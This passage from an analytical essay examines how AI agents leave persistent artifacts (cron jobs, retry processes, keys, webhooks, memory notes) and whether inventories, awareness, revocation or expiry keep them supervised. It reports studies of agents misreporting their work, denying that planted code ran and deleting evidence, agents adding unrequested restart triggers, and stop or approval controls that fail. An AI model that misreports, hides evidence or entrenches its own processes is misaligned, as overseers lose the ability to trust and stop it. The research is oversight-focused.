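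The three grades do not rank artifacts by danger, though they are easy to read that way. The key is inert data, yet it could give anyone who finds it access to the firm's sales figures. The retry process is the only artifact that is always running, and it only repeats failed transfers. A useful inventory entry would therefore record both the grade and the kind. An owner who reads "inert, authority" would know to consider who else might find the key, and one who reads "dormant, task" would know to find out which event will restart the work.

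Reporting stored data, dormant triggers and running processes separately also makes vague claims easier to test. For memory alone, Zhu and Cai want separate tests of whether a system recalls an item, identifies its source, corrects it and deletes it. A product could do well on recall and still keep a preference that its user has withdrawn.

### Would a ban on running processes be enough?

A narrow rule would count only running processes as persistence. This rule has some appeal because, of the three, only a running process can act without a further event. An administrator can also list processes in seconds, and the rule would not affect anyone's files.

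In the sales export, however, this rule would catch only the retry process, which ends at the next reboot anyway. An inspection at noon would miss the nightly job, which runs at midnight. It would miss the webhook at any hour, because the firm's computers may be running nothing for it. The supplier's server waits for the triggering event, and that server would be running with or without the webhook. A company agent that has been idle for months can likewise have nothing running and a webhook still open.

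Triggers can also undo the enforcement of such a ban. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a contained experiment in which, in two runs, agents set up triggers without being told to that would restart a process after someone killed it. An administrator who killed the process and then checked the list of running processes would think it had been stopped for good.

So a workable definition has to include dormant triggers, and probably some inert data too. At the default heartbeat interval, an instruction in a file that the agent always loads can take effect within half an hour. The nightly job runs less often than that, so it would be odd to count the job but not the instruction.

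### Would it be better to count every leftover?

The opposite rule would count anything an agent leaves behind. Nobody would then need to predict what a later session will read, but the rule would also cover ordinary logs and caches. A cache is a stored copy that saves a program from repeating work, and the program usually rebuilds it after deletion. Forbidding caches would slow systems down without improving supervision.

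Deleting logs can cause data loss. *From Trace to Fix* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to recover six missing database records. The only copy was in the database's log, a 16,512-byte file that might look like clutter. The agent opened the database in the ordinary way, and the read succeeded but deleted the log. The agent had not tried to back up the log until then, so it had no copy. It rebuilt the log repeatedly, but the same kind of read kept deleting it, and the run timed out and scored zero. A rule requiring agents to remove every leftover would make such losses more likely.

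People also use logs to find the other artifacts. If the agent deleted the record of its commands to comply with the rule, the firm would find it harder to discover the webhook. Rollback traceability requires agents to leave more records behind.

Ding and colleagues consider a related objection to their survey, that most stored state is disposable and controlling it carefully would waste effort. They reply that their requirements apply only where a system both keeps the state and can act on it with real consequences. That limit would exempt most caches but still cover a cached login.

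A log may still affect a later agent that reads it. In the inherited-work experiments by Li and colleagues, the second agent might have access to the first one's command history. *OBLIVION* (2026) draws on older research into uninstalling software and treats removing a skill from an agent as a problem of reachability. Deleting the skill's entry isn't enough if the agent can still reach a transcript or helper file and rebuild the skill from it.

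Reachability is also a reasonable test for inert data. The owner can ask whether any program or agent now in use will load the item as an instruction, use it to log in, or turn it back into something that runs. An export log that only engineers read would count as ordinary storage. The memory note would count as persistence, and so would the key if a job or another person could access it.

The answer can change even if nobody touches the item. Suppose the firm stops using the agent but keeps its folder of notes, and two years later installs an assistant that searches all company files. The new assistant could then find the old instruction to use the service account. If the firm updated its inventory only when artifacts changed, it would miss this, so it would also have to check its old files whenever it added something new that could read them.

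## Is it enough that a responsible person knows?

An inventory is of little use unless somebody reads it, so perhaps an artifact is supervised if a responsible person knows about it. By this criterion, the nightly job (a) from the sales export would pass because the agent named it in its final message. The retry process (b), the service account (c) and the webhook (d) would fail because the agent mentioned none of them. The criterion fits a common worry that agents leave surprises behind. It also allows automation that people want, such as a backup that runs every night for years, as long as someone knows about it.

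The memory note (e) is harder to place. Anyone at the firm could read it in the agent's settings, but nobody has opened them.

### Knowledge, notice and what someone should have known

A person has actual knowledge of an artifact if they could say, when asked, that it exists and roughly what it does. They have notice if the information is somewhere they could read it, such as a settings page, a log or the mailbox that receives cron's output. The firm has notice of the memory note but no knowledge of it. If notice counted as knowledge, a firm could make every artifact count as supervised by keeping a longer log. Notice is still somewhat useful because it gives anyone who becomes suspicious somewhere to look.

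Lawyers use the term "constructive knowledge" for what a person should have known, whether or not they did. An employee who gives an agent administrator rights and never asks what it set up arguably should have known about the service account. That may justify holding the employee or the firm responsible for any damage, but it's a poor reason to call the account supervised, because nobody will withdraw a key they don't know about. The criterion therefore has to require actual knowledge.

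That knowledge also has to be detailed enough to act on, unlike what OpenAI's staff first knew about the misused software store.

### Whose knowledge counts?

At least four parties could know about the webhook: the employee who asked for the repair, the firm, the company that developed the agent, and the supplier. The supplier's server holds the registration, and the developer may have a log of the session that created it. Neither company would know from these records that nobody at the firm had asked for the webhook.

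Developers sometimes create the artifact themselves. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a task called "Weekly finances update", and existing users of the finance feature may get one notification about it. OpenAI knows the feature exists, but a user who missed the notification might not. If the developer's knowledge were enough, every built-in background feature would count as supervised from the start, including the Grok Bot check-ins that the bot denied making.

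The user's knowledge isn't always enough either. Suppose an employee has an agent send the firm's sales figures to a private account every night. The employee knows about the job, but the firm would hardly call it supervised.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a person or a company. They note that responsibility may extend beyond the employee who uses an agent to the managers who review its actions and the company. The identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when necessary. A supplier that saw a webhook firing hundreds of times a night could then find someone to ask about it, without knowing anything else about the firm's agents.

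The most workable answer is probably that the person responsible for the affected systems or data has to know. For a reminder in someone's own calendar, that is the user. For the webhook, it is whoever runs the firm's sales export, and the supplier needs only a way to reach that person.

### What an inventory would contain

An inventory entry should tell that person enough to decide whether the artifact should stay. Eight fields would cover most of it:

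| Field | Entry for the webhook (d) |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Webhook registered at the supplier |
| Creator | The agent session that repaired the export |
| Owner | None |
| Purpose | Start another repair when the export fails |
| Permissions | Whatever the new session can use, including the service account |
| Trigger | A failed export |
| End date | None |
| Removal method | Delete it through the agent's account at the supplier |

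Filling in this entry would have shown, on the day of the repair, that the webhook has no owner and that nobody at the firm can remove it.

### Who fills it in?

The agent is the obvious candidate because it can explain why it created something, but agents' reports leave out a lot. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with the full records of their work, using the same questions about the state of each task. The reports fell short of the records by 40.7 percentage points across 37 tasks and 4,799 valid questions. Direct questions recovered much more than routine reports, so a firm could end every session by asking the agent which processes, schedules, accounts, keys and webhooks it had created.

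The answer could still be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the largest group of misleading claims overstated how far the work had succeeded. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its changes to a new branch (a separate line of work) instead of the one under review. An inventory based on that report would list the job as finished and might omit the new branch.

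An agent can notice a problem and still leave it out of its final report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in environments where a planted file could run in place of a software module with the same name. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agents denied that the code had run, although independent monitoring had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

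Alternatively, the harness could record every call that creates an artifact. It already runs the agent's tool calls, so this doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the sales export, it could record the command that edited the crontab, the command that started the retry process, and the edit that saved the memory note.

A log of calls has gaps too. If the agent runs an installation script that adds three schedules, the log may show only one command. If it registers the webhook in a browser, the log may show a series of clicks that somebody has to interpret. The harness also can't determine what an artifact is for or who should own it. It won't record anything that the webhook's later sessions create unless those sessions write to the same inventory.

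Using both methods would be better than either alone. The harness can list what appeared, the agent can explain it, and anything the harness lists that the agent leaves out deserves a closer look. System checks can catch some of what both miss. In the module-shadowing trials, some agents deleted or overwrote the file that showed the planted code had run, but separate file-system logs kept the evidence. Such checks work only on systems the firm can inspect, so they wouldn't find the webhook at the supplier.

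### Designs that make leftovers easier to find

Casheekar and Tangirala propose a similar inventory for evaluators, called an open-effects record. Each entry names the system that controls the operation or resource and includes a handle, such as a job or process number. The evaluator can use the handle to check the system directly instead of relying on the agent's description. The entry also distinguishes a requested cancellation from a confirmed one and gives the time and source of the latest check.

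A firm could usefully add the handle and the dated check to its inventory. The inventory would also need an owner, a purpose and an end date, which the open-effects record lacks because evaluators mainly want to know whether an effect could change a result. Tool software, system monitors and agents can all supply entries. Casheekar and Tangirala warn that an empty record doesn't show that nothing remains, and they haven't tested whether the record helps evaluators find more effects.

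The agenda in *Synergy* turns scheduled items into recorded sessions and can send the results to the owner's home screen or to another session. It also regularly wakes Anima, which the designers call a "hidden internal agent", to reflect, organise its knowledge, plan and sometimes contact others. Anima's runs presumably leave traces too, but an owner who has never heard of Anima has little reason to look for them. The experiments measured whether stored experience improved the agent's scores, not whether owners notice scheduled work.

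Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs, which are unique identifiers for individual instances of an agent, each with its own user, history, tools and memory. An ID could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. If the webhook's midnight sessions carried an ID linked to the original repair, an engineer who noticed a strange login could trace it back. Existing login tokens don't make this possible, because each belongs to one service and can't connect an agent's activity at the supplier with its activity inside the firm.

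Attackers could steal agent IDs, and an ID is useful only where other parties recognise it. The nightly job contains no agent, so its inventory entry would have to store the ID of the agent that created it. Even then, an ID would mainly help people investigate an artifact they had already noticed.

### What current assistants list

Several assistants already give users part of an inventory. ChatGPT's Scheduled page lists current tasks and lets users review their results and schedules. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes a similar page for Google's agent, with ongoing, paused and completed schedules shown separately. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, users can see upcoming and past runs, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. When Claude proposes a task, it shows the name, schedule and instructions and waits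 for the user to click "Schedule". A user who reads the proposal starts with actual knowledge of the task.

These lists don't cover everything, even within one company's products. OpenAI keeps Codex automations separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, and Google treats Spark schedules and the scheduled actions in ordinary Gemini chats as different features. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's list includes loops whose timing the agent chose, but users view it by asking the agent.

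A user's knowledge can also go out of date. On many plans, Cowork automatically moves scheduled tasks from the user's computer to the cloud, where they run even when the computer is asleep. Someone who set up a task expecting it to stop whenever they closed their laptop could now be wrong without having changed anything. A ChatGPT task can also finish a run without posting an update, so the lack of an update doesn't mean the task didn't run.

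Memory is harder to review. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. A user could read the whole summary and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had no note on a subject. Gemini Spark's remote browser keeps sign-in data for later sessions. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* explains how to delete all of this data at once, but not how to see which logins it contains.

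### Too many artifacts to know about

A complete inventory might be too long for anyone to know. ChatGPT allows 15 active tasks per user on its Enterprise plan, and Gemini Spark allows 50 active schedules. A firm with 1,000 employees could therefore have 15,000 active ChatGPT tasks, in addition to any crontab lines, keys or webhooks. Notices about each run would be even harder to keep up with, since one user's event-triggered tasks in ChatGPT can run up to 720 times a day.

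One remedy is an exception report, which lists only entries that break a rule, for example because they have no owner, no end date or more access than their purpose requires. OpenClaw has a simple version, with one command that lists all background tasks and another that reports only those with issues. An exception report based on the inventory above would flag the webhook. However, it can't flag an artifact missing from the inventory, and it would miss a job that nobody needs any more if the job's entry broke no rule. OpenClaw also deletes the records of finished tasks after seven days, so an owner returning from two weeks' holiday might find no record of a task that ran while they were away.

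Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted automated system could replace the user as reviewer, especially when monitoring flags many actions. This would help with volume, but the awareness criterion requires a person to know. A reasonable compromise is for the owner to know some artifacts only by category. For example, the owner probably only needs to know that every export has a retry process that ends at the next reboot. Keys and webhooks need individual attention, because one stolen key could expose the sales figures and one webhook can keep starting agents.

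Another remedy is to ask the owner periodically whether they still want each artifact. This can catch a job that is properly recorded but that nobody needs, and a thoughtful reply is better evidence of knowledge than an unread message. But an owner asked quarterly about each of 50 schedules would get 200 requests a year, and would probably approve most without reading them. Asking less often about harmless items, and requiring a sentence on what each important one is for, might produce better answers.

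A firm also has to decide what happens when nobody replies to a request to confirm that a job should continue. If the job continues anyway, the request has made no difference. If it stops, the automatic stop is the safeguard, and the owner's knowledge matters only when they want to keep the job.

### Knowing about a job without controlling it

Google warns that if a Spark schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Google also describes active supervision as the most important protection against Spark's risks. That is hard to reconcile with schedules, which people set up largely so they don't have to be there. A user who knows exactly what a schedule does and when it runs might still be asleep when it goes wrong.

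The webhook presents the same problem even when everyone at the firm is awake. Suppose the firm appoints an owner, who learns the webhook's purpose, trigger and permissions. The owner can watch the midnight sessions start but still can't delete the registration. Under the awareness criterion, the webhook becomes supervised as soon as the owner learns these details, even though it runs exactly as before.

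An administrator can also end the retry process without knowing about it, by rebooting the computer for some other reason. But that happens by luck, and nobody has decided whether the process should have continued. The owner needs to know about the process to make that decision, and also needs some way to carry it out.

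## Is it enough that someone can revoke it?

Suppose an artifact counts as supervised if a responsible person can stop it. In the sales export, the firm could delete the nightly job (a), kill the retry process (b), disable the service account (c) and edit the memory note (e). It couldn't remove the webhook (d), so the webhook wouldn't count as supervised, even if its owner knew all about it.

This criterion also fits the worry behind the termination principle. But "stop" can mean several things, and an artifact may survive some of them.

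### Four ways to stop something

| Act | What the firm might do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | End the agent's current session | All five artifacts |
| Withdraw credentials | Disable the service account's key | The webhook, the note, and work that a service has already accepted |
| Cancel pending work | Delete the nightly job and kill the retry process | The key, the webhook, and files already sent |
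| Undo effects | Restore a changed setting, or ask a recipient to delete a file | Anything that somebody has read or copied |

People use "revocation" for more than one of these. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses it to mean ending an agent's active session, and uses "deprovisioning" to mean permanently removing the agent's identity and permissions. If a company only revokes an agent in this sense, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems. Even if the firm in the sales export ended every session, the supplier would still recognise the agent's account.

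*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent also depends on how far an operation has got. If the firm withdraws access before the nightly job connects, the job can't send the file. If the supplier is already processing the file, the result depends on whether the supplier checks permission again. Once a recipient has the sales figures, withdrawing access can't recall them. The firm may not know which of these has happened, because a service can block a duplicate request without reporting whether the original went through.

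It is more sensible to ask whether someone can prevent further effects than whether someone can undo every effect, since a job that sends one email would fail the second test. Repairing the damage is better treated as a separate problem.

### Stop buttons that miss something

Even stopping the model is less reliable than it sounds. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs were tiny and involved no language model. Each one wrote to a log when its action took effect, so Khan could see whether anything happened after the framework reported a stop.

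In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. Three of the frameworks did stop tools that were written to be interruptible. LangGraph's JavaScript version didn't stop even interruptible tools.

Timeouts varied more. Some frameworks let the action take effect after reporting a timeout, and CrewAI reported the timeout only once the late action was complete. OpenAI's kit didn't allow its timeout on tools it couldn't interrupt, which at least avoided misleading users.

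Approval steps had a worse problem. Five of the six frameworks can pause to ask a person before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could run during the pause. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request took effect before anyone answered, while all 363 that came after the approval step waited. A faster reviewer wouldn't have helped, because the actions finished before the framework gave anyone a chance to reject them.

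These tests show that the failures exist but don't measure how common they are. When real models drove the frameworks, actions bypassed the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise. A failed cancellation usually lets through only one action that was already under way, which may be a file transfer or a large payment.

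A2A is a protocol for communication between agents, and its designers acknowledge that cancellation can fail. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls in several agent systems, quotes them as saying that A2A attempts cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". The protocol also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them individually.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what a stop should guarantee. Its tests checked that after the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts, no request goes to the model, and helper agents stop too. It also requires the harness to then exit properly and run its session-end hooks, which are commands set to run when a session closes, but it leaves that requirement open. If those hooks do the clean-up, a crash at that point could leave all five artifacts in place. One stop test also failed once in ten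 runs, and nobody found the cause.

Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through and that blocks any action from a cancelled run. In the tests, it blocked all the violations as long as no action could bypass it. The nightly job would bypass it unless somebody had connected the job to the gate too.

### A token with fifty minutes left

Withdrawing credentials seems more dependable because it doesn't need the agent to cooperate. Much depends on how the service checks them.

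OAuth is a common standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. An authorization server gives the program an access token to present with each request, and often a refresh token to exchange for new access tokens. A 2013 standard, RFC 7009, lets the program request that the server invalidate a token.

Some services check every token with the authorization server, so they detect a revocation almost at once, unless they reuse a saved answer. Others accept self-contained tokens, which carry their permissions and expiry time under the authorization server's digital signature. The service can verify the signature by itself, which is faster and works when the authorization server is down. But it can't detect that someone has revoked the token, so it will accept the token until it expires.

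Suppose the agent receives a self-contained access token that lasts 60 minutes, and the firm withdraws the agent's refresh token at minute 10. The agent can't get another access token, but the one it has still works for up to 50 more minutes. If it makes one request every ten seconds, it could make 300 more requests in that time. Shorter-lived tokens would reduce this number but would have to be renewed more often.

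Now suppose that at minute 5 the agent had started a process on another machine and given it the service account's key, which expires after 90 days. The process doesn't use the agent's token, so stopping that token's renewal doesn't affect it. By minute 60 the agent has lost its access, but the process will keep its own for nearly 90 more days. To end that access sooner, the firm has to know about the key and revoke it too.

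Work can also outlast the credential that authorised it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that before anyone revokes a token, an agent may have used it to create another token, start a lasting job or approve an operation that won't check the token again. For example, the agent could use its token at minute 50 to book a transfer for midnight. If the supplier checks permission only when it takes the booking, the transfer goes ahead even if someone revokes the token before midnight.

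One answer is for the service to check permission again when a change becomes permanent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that notices and tools for looking up current permission helped agents follow the rules. But someone can withdraw permission just after the agent has looked, so the service still has to check.

### Ending permission when its reason ends

Agents often get access for a whole task when they need it for only one part. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a monitor that grants temporary access and withdraws it when the reason for it no longer applies. In the main example, a coding agent needs a second file to finish a change. Portico grants access and revokes it when the tests pass. If the agent then tries to use the old permission, Portico blocks the attempt.

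The comparison system gave the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. Both systems did equally well on the tasks. Afterwards, Portico refused all 10 attempts to reuse old permissions, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In a separate audit of forbidden changes, Portico blocked all 6 and the comparison system allowed all 6. A system that never revokes access will allow reuse, so these numbers confirm that Portico's mechanism works but don't measure how often agents would reuse old access if left alone.

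Portico relies on events, such as a test that Portico ran itself or a person's decision, to determine whether part of the task is complete, rather than on the agent's report. This avoids the problem of unreliable reports described earlier, but someone has to specify the events in advance, which would be hard for a vague assignment.

The tests ran requests one at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that when several run at once, the system must check again immediately before each effect, or revocation will stop new requests but not those already approved. Revocation also doesn't erase the agent's memory. The agent may still remember the file's name, just as the memory note would still contain the service account's name after the firm had disabled the account.

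### Proving that nothing is left

A firm might want to know that everything started under one permission has ended. Zhu and Wang call a version of this condition "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original permission, such as permission to repair the export, and later keys, jobs and subtasks draw their authority from it.

They give an example in which all the usual signs that work has stopped are misleading. A remote worker serves two grants, A and B. Work under A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still act on the reservation. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but would also stop legitimate work under B.

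Their protocol has five main steps:

1. A permanent record marks the grant as ended, and nobody can issue new permission under it.
2. The system identifies all work that relies on the grant. Work that could rely on another valid grant may continue, but only after an explicit switch to it. Work that needs both grants can't continue.
3. Every service that can carry out a protected action starts refusing requests under the old grant.
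4. Each service accounts for what is left, including actions it accepted before it began refusing.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed statements and gives a verdict.

For each service *p*, let *b*ₚ be the moment it begins refusing the old grant. Quiescence requires that *p* accepted no relevant action under the grant from *b*ₚ onward, and that every such action it accepted earlier has a receipt. Every message in transit between services when the grant ended must also have a known outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise a message could go unnoticed, as in Dijkstra and Scholten's networks.

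The verdict can be quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. Missing evidence always gives "indeterminate", however long the verifier waits. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly reports quiescence if its conditions hold, but the conditions are demanding, and the sales export would fail most of them:

| Condition | The sales export |
|---|---|
| The record of the ended grant survives a restart | Possible, if the firm keeps such a record |
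| The system can list every job, key, schedule and message | The firm knows of only one artifact |
| Each item shows which grant it relies on | None does |
| Every protected action passes through a service that can refuse the old grant | The firm can arrange this on its own systems but not at the supplier |
| Every message between services has a known outcome | The supplier may not report one |

The researchers ran 17 test cases. In five, a worker had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still went through in the two cases with only a cancellation, and in the one where the grant had ended but the service hadn't begun refusing it. The service blocked the action in the other two cases, where it was refusing the old grant. It also blocked the action after a restart, and when another process was working from out-of-date information.

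All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified beforehand. A separate checking program gave the same results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to break the protocol's rules. The tests ran on a local stand-in with harmless actions and no outside provider, so they show that the software worked as intended in those 17 cases, but they don't measure how often it would stop real agents.

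Trouble would probably start with outside providers. Two remote systems can look identical to the firm when only one still has an action waiting. If the provider can't list the webhook, refuse it or confirm its removal, the verdict stays indeterminate.

Zhu and Wang also cite Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), which uses four categories of evidence that an agent has finished: authority, execution, commitment and operational state. Lee's method checks this evidence against a declared standard but doesn't carry out the shutdown.

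A proof like this would be excessive for every nightly export, but the "indeterminate" verdict is still useful. If a firm has asked the supplier to delete the webhook and has not heard back, it should record the webhook's status as unknown rather than removed.

Zhu and Wang also use "quiescence" narrowly, to mean only that a process can't take new protected actions under the old grant. The process may keep running, the task may be unfinished, and earlier effects remain.

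### Shutting down in the right order

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes a more practical procedure, coordinated shutdown, for organisations that test AI systems. The test environment logs the work that each agent starts or delegates, and the agents can't alter the log. When a run has to stop, a controller uses the log to find the related work, cancels whatever is running or pending, disables schedules and withdraws access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. A separate verifier then checks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions.

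The order matters because stopping one thing can start another. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

The sales export has a similar problem. Suppose the nightly job logs in through the service account, and the firm disables that account first. The export then fails and triggers the webhook, which starts a new agent session. That session finds the account disabled and may look for another way in. The firm should disable the webhook first, or at least block its messages, and then disable the account.

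If a run is already doing harm, Lu would have the controller stop it immediately and verify afterwards. A successful check confirms only the conditions the verifier examined. If records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of catching everything.

The procedure covers only what the evaluator controls. It can't necessarily reverse a change to another organisation's system or retrieve information that has left the test environment. AISI ran into this limit with its agents' GitHub accounts. Lu concludes that this makes preventing escape even more important. The article describes a design but reports no tests of it, so it's unclear how often the records would be complete enough to rely on.

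### Revoking authority in law

Lawyers dealt with this problem in human agents long before computers. In common-law countries, a principal can generally end an agent's authority by telling the agent. But the agent's actions may still bind the principal if outsiders who haven't heard about the change reasonably believe that the agent still has authority, perhaps because the principal has always honoured the agent's orders. This is called apparent authority, and it is why a company that dismisses its purchasing manager should also tell its suppliers.

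How far these rules apply to AI agents is unsettled, but they suggest that revoking an agent's authority involves both disabling its access and notifying the people who deal with it. Disabling a key stops a program from logging in, but it doesn't notify the supplier that the agent has stopped acting for the firm, so the supplier might accept an order from the agent's remaining account in good faith. Conversely, if a director formally withdraws an agent's authority, its nightly cron job will still run until someone disables it.

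In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to log in, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They argue that a responsible director or public official could not authorise an autonomous agent without measures to limit its authority and allow it to be revoked. Published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, they say, even if nobody could predict exactly what a given agent would do. This is their interpretation of what the law requires, and they propose their own legal and technical system as the answer. If courts accept their argument, a firm that can't remove the webhook may have a legal problem as well as a technical one.

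### Who holds the switch, and does it work?

It isn't enough that someone can revoke it, because someone nearly always can. The supplier, for example, could delete the webhook this afternoon. The person responsible for the affected systems must be able to revoke it, or have somebody who must do so when asked. A support address that may reply next week offers little protection, as does a switch that works only through the agent or its account. Someone else should also be able to revoke it when the responsible person is on holiday.

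How fast revocation must work depends on what the artifact can do in the meantime. A job that runs at midnight gives its owner all day to delete it, while fifty minutes of remaining access could be enough to copy every sales record the firm has. The delay includes the time it takes to notice the problem, find the right control and use it, plus any time left on a token. A reasonable rule would be that the whole delay must be shorter than the time the artifact needs to cause irreversible harm. By that rule, a slow switch is fine for a weekly report, but automated payments need a check before each one because no switch that depends on human reaction is fast enough.

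Khan's results are a good reason to test an off switch before relying on it, because the frameworks reported that they had stopped when they had not. A firm could test a revocation by withdrawing the key at a quiet time, waiting through the next scheduled run and checking whether anything still logs in. The test might also reveal that the firm's website depends on the same key, which is better to learn before a break-in. Most people don't need to test deleting a crontab line, but keys with several copies, and anything registered at another company, probably deserve a test, repeated when the setup changes.

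### A switch that nobody knows to use

An administrator could kill the retry process in seconds and disable the service account in a minute or two, so both are supervised by the revocability criterion. But nobody responsible at the firm knows that either exists, so nobody will do it. The criterion can't be a test of supervision, because almost any forgotten job on a computer with an administrator would meet it.

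The firm may not need to know about each artifact if it has one switch for everything. It could give the agent its own identity, make every key and job depend on that identity, and disable them all in an emergency. This would help most in the first hour of an incident, when nobody has a complete list. xAI's setting for turning off Grok Bot's background check-ins works a little like this, since an administrator doesn't have to find each request.

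A general switch only helps if someone has a reason to use it. It also stops work that people want, so the owner of a nightly export would hesitate to use it over a vague suspicion. And it wouldn't affect the webhook. The owner needs to know fewer details with such a switch, but must at least know that the agent leaves things running and that the switch exists.

Someone who can revoke the job must also know about it, or be reachable by someone who does. In many firms, the employee who asked for the repair knows about the nightly job, but only an administrator who has never heard of it can delete it. That is enough if the employee knows whom to call. If the employee has moved to another team and the administrator sees only an unfamiliar line in a crontab, the administrator may well leave it alone for fear of breaking something.

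## Can expiry and disposable environments end persistence by default?

Expiry, the fourth criterion, means that everything an agent creates ends at a set time unless a person renews it. An administrator who is afraid to delete an unfamiliar crontab line can leave it alone, and the job will still stop.

In the sales export, only the service account's key (c) has an end date. The retry process (b) would stop at a reboot, but a reboot with no set date hardly counts as expiry. A firm that adopted this rule would have to add end dates to nearly everything, and the supplier may not offer them for webhooks.

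### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed an expiry rule for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. A copy becomes outdated when somebody changes the original. The server therefore gives each computer a lease, meaning "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". Until the lease ends, the server won't change the file without that computer's approval.

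In their example, a workstation loads a program under a ten-second lease. Five seconds later it can use its copy again without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check with the server first. When someone installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one of them has crashed, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change, so nobody has to find the crashed machine.

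Shorter leases require more frequent checks. If a computer reads files *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one request covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more. For files that no other computer is using, checking traffic falls to roughly 1/(1 + *Rt*) of what it would be without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts checking traffic to about 10% of that level. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so a much longer lease would have reduced it very little.

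A person has to renew an agent's artifacts, so shorter terms take up more of that person's time. If a job is equally likely to become useless at any point in its term, it will run for half a term too long on average. A weekly term means 52 renewals a year and three and a half days of unwanted running, while a 90-day term means about four renewals and 45 days.

Leases also depend on clocks. A computer whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. An agent with administrator rights could change its machine's clock or edit the end date, so the service that grants access should enforce the limit.

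A time-to-live is a looser arrangement. The internet's naming system attaches one to each address it gives out, and other computers keep the address for that long. As Gray and Cheriton point out, the address can change in the meantime, because nobody has promised not to change it. The limit on the service account's key is similarly loose. It stops the key from working on day 91, but somebody could copy all the sales figures on day 1.

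### A token that never lapses in practice

Suppose a program logs in with a token that lasts 15 minutes and automatically requests a new one every 10. At minute 10, it gets a token that lasts until minute 25, and it keeps renewing this way, so it always has between 5 and 15 minutes of access left. Over 90 days, it would use 12,960 tokens without its access ever lapsing.

The short limit is still useful because a thief who copies a token can use it for 15 minutes at most, and a program that crashes soon loses its access. But a forgotten program usually hasn't crashed, and automatic renewal is evidence only that it is running, not that anybody still wants it. Gray and Cheriton noticed the same problem with file leases, where a computer that renews ahead of time keeps asking for extensions even when it is idle.

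It therefore matters a great deal who renews:

| Arrangement | If nobody at the firm acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, with no renewal | The access ends | It also ends when people still need it |
| Renewal by a person | The access ends | The person may be away, or may approve without looking |
| Renewal by the agent | The access continues | Forgotten work continues too |

Access that an agent can renew by itself fails the expiry criterion, however short each term is. A firm could allow these renewals but set an overall limit that only a person can extend. For example, the agent could renew its token every ten minutes for up to 30 days, after which the login service would reject renewals until an employee approved another 30 days.

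The service that grants access could also renew it. For widely used system programs, Gray and Cheriton had the server extend everyone's leases at regular intervals and leave a file out of the next extension when it needed to change. A firm could renew its jobs' tokens from a central list in the same way. Removing a job from the list would end its access within 15 minutes, even if nobody could reach the machine it ran on. But a forgotten job would stay on the list indefinitely unless its entry also expired.

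There may be another reason not to let the agent control renewal. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* argues that a capable agent with a long-term goal may find it rational to keep its money, computing power and credentials, because losing them would hinder that goal. This argument is theoretical, not based on observation. A simple renewal script produces the same result without having a goal.

### Zittrain's step limit

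In 2024, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed a time-to-live for agents themselves. He explained the idea in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview about his *Atlantic* article "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". He worried that an agent can keep running after whoever started it has gone. A subscription provides a natural checkpoint because somebody has to keep paying, and the payments can be traced to that person. But someone could buy ten years of computing in advance, much as people reserve a domain name, and then forget about it.

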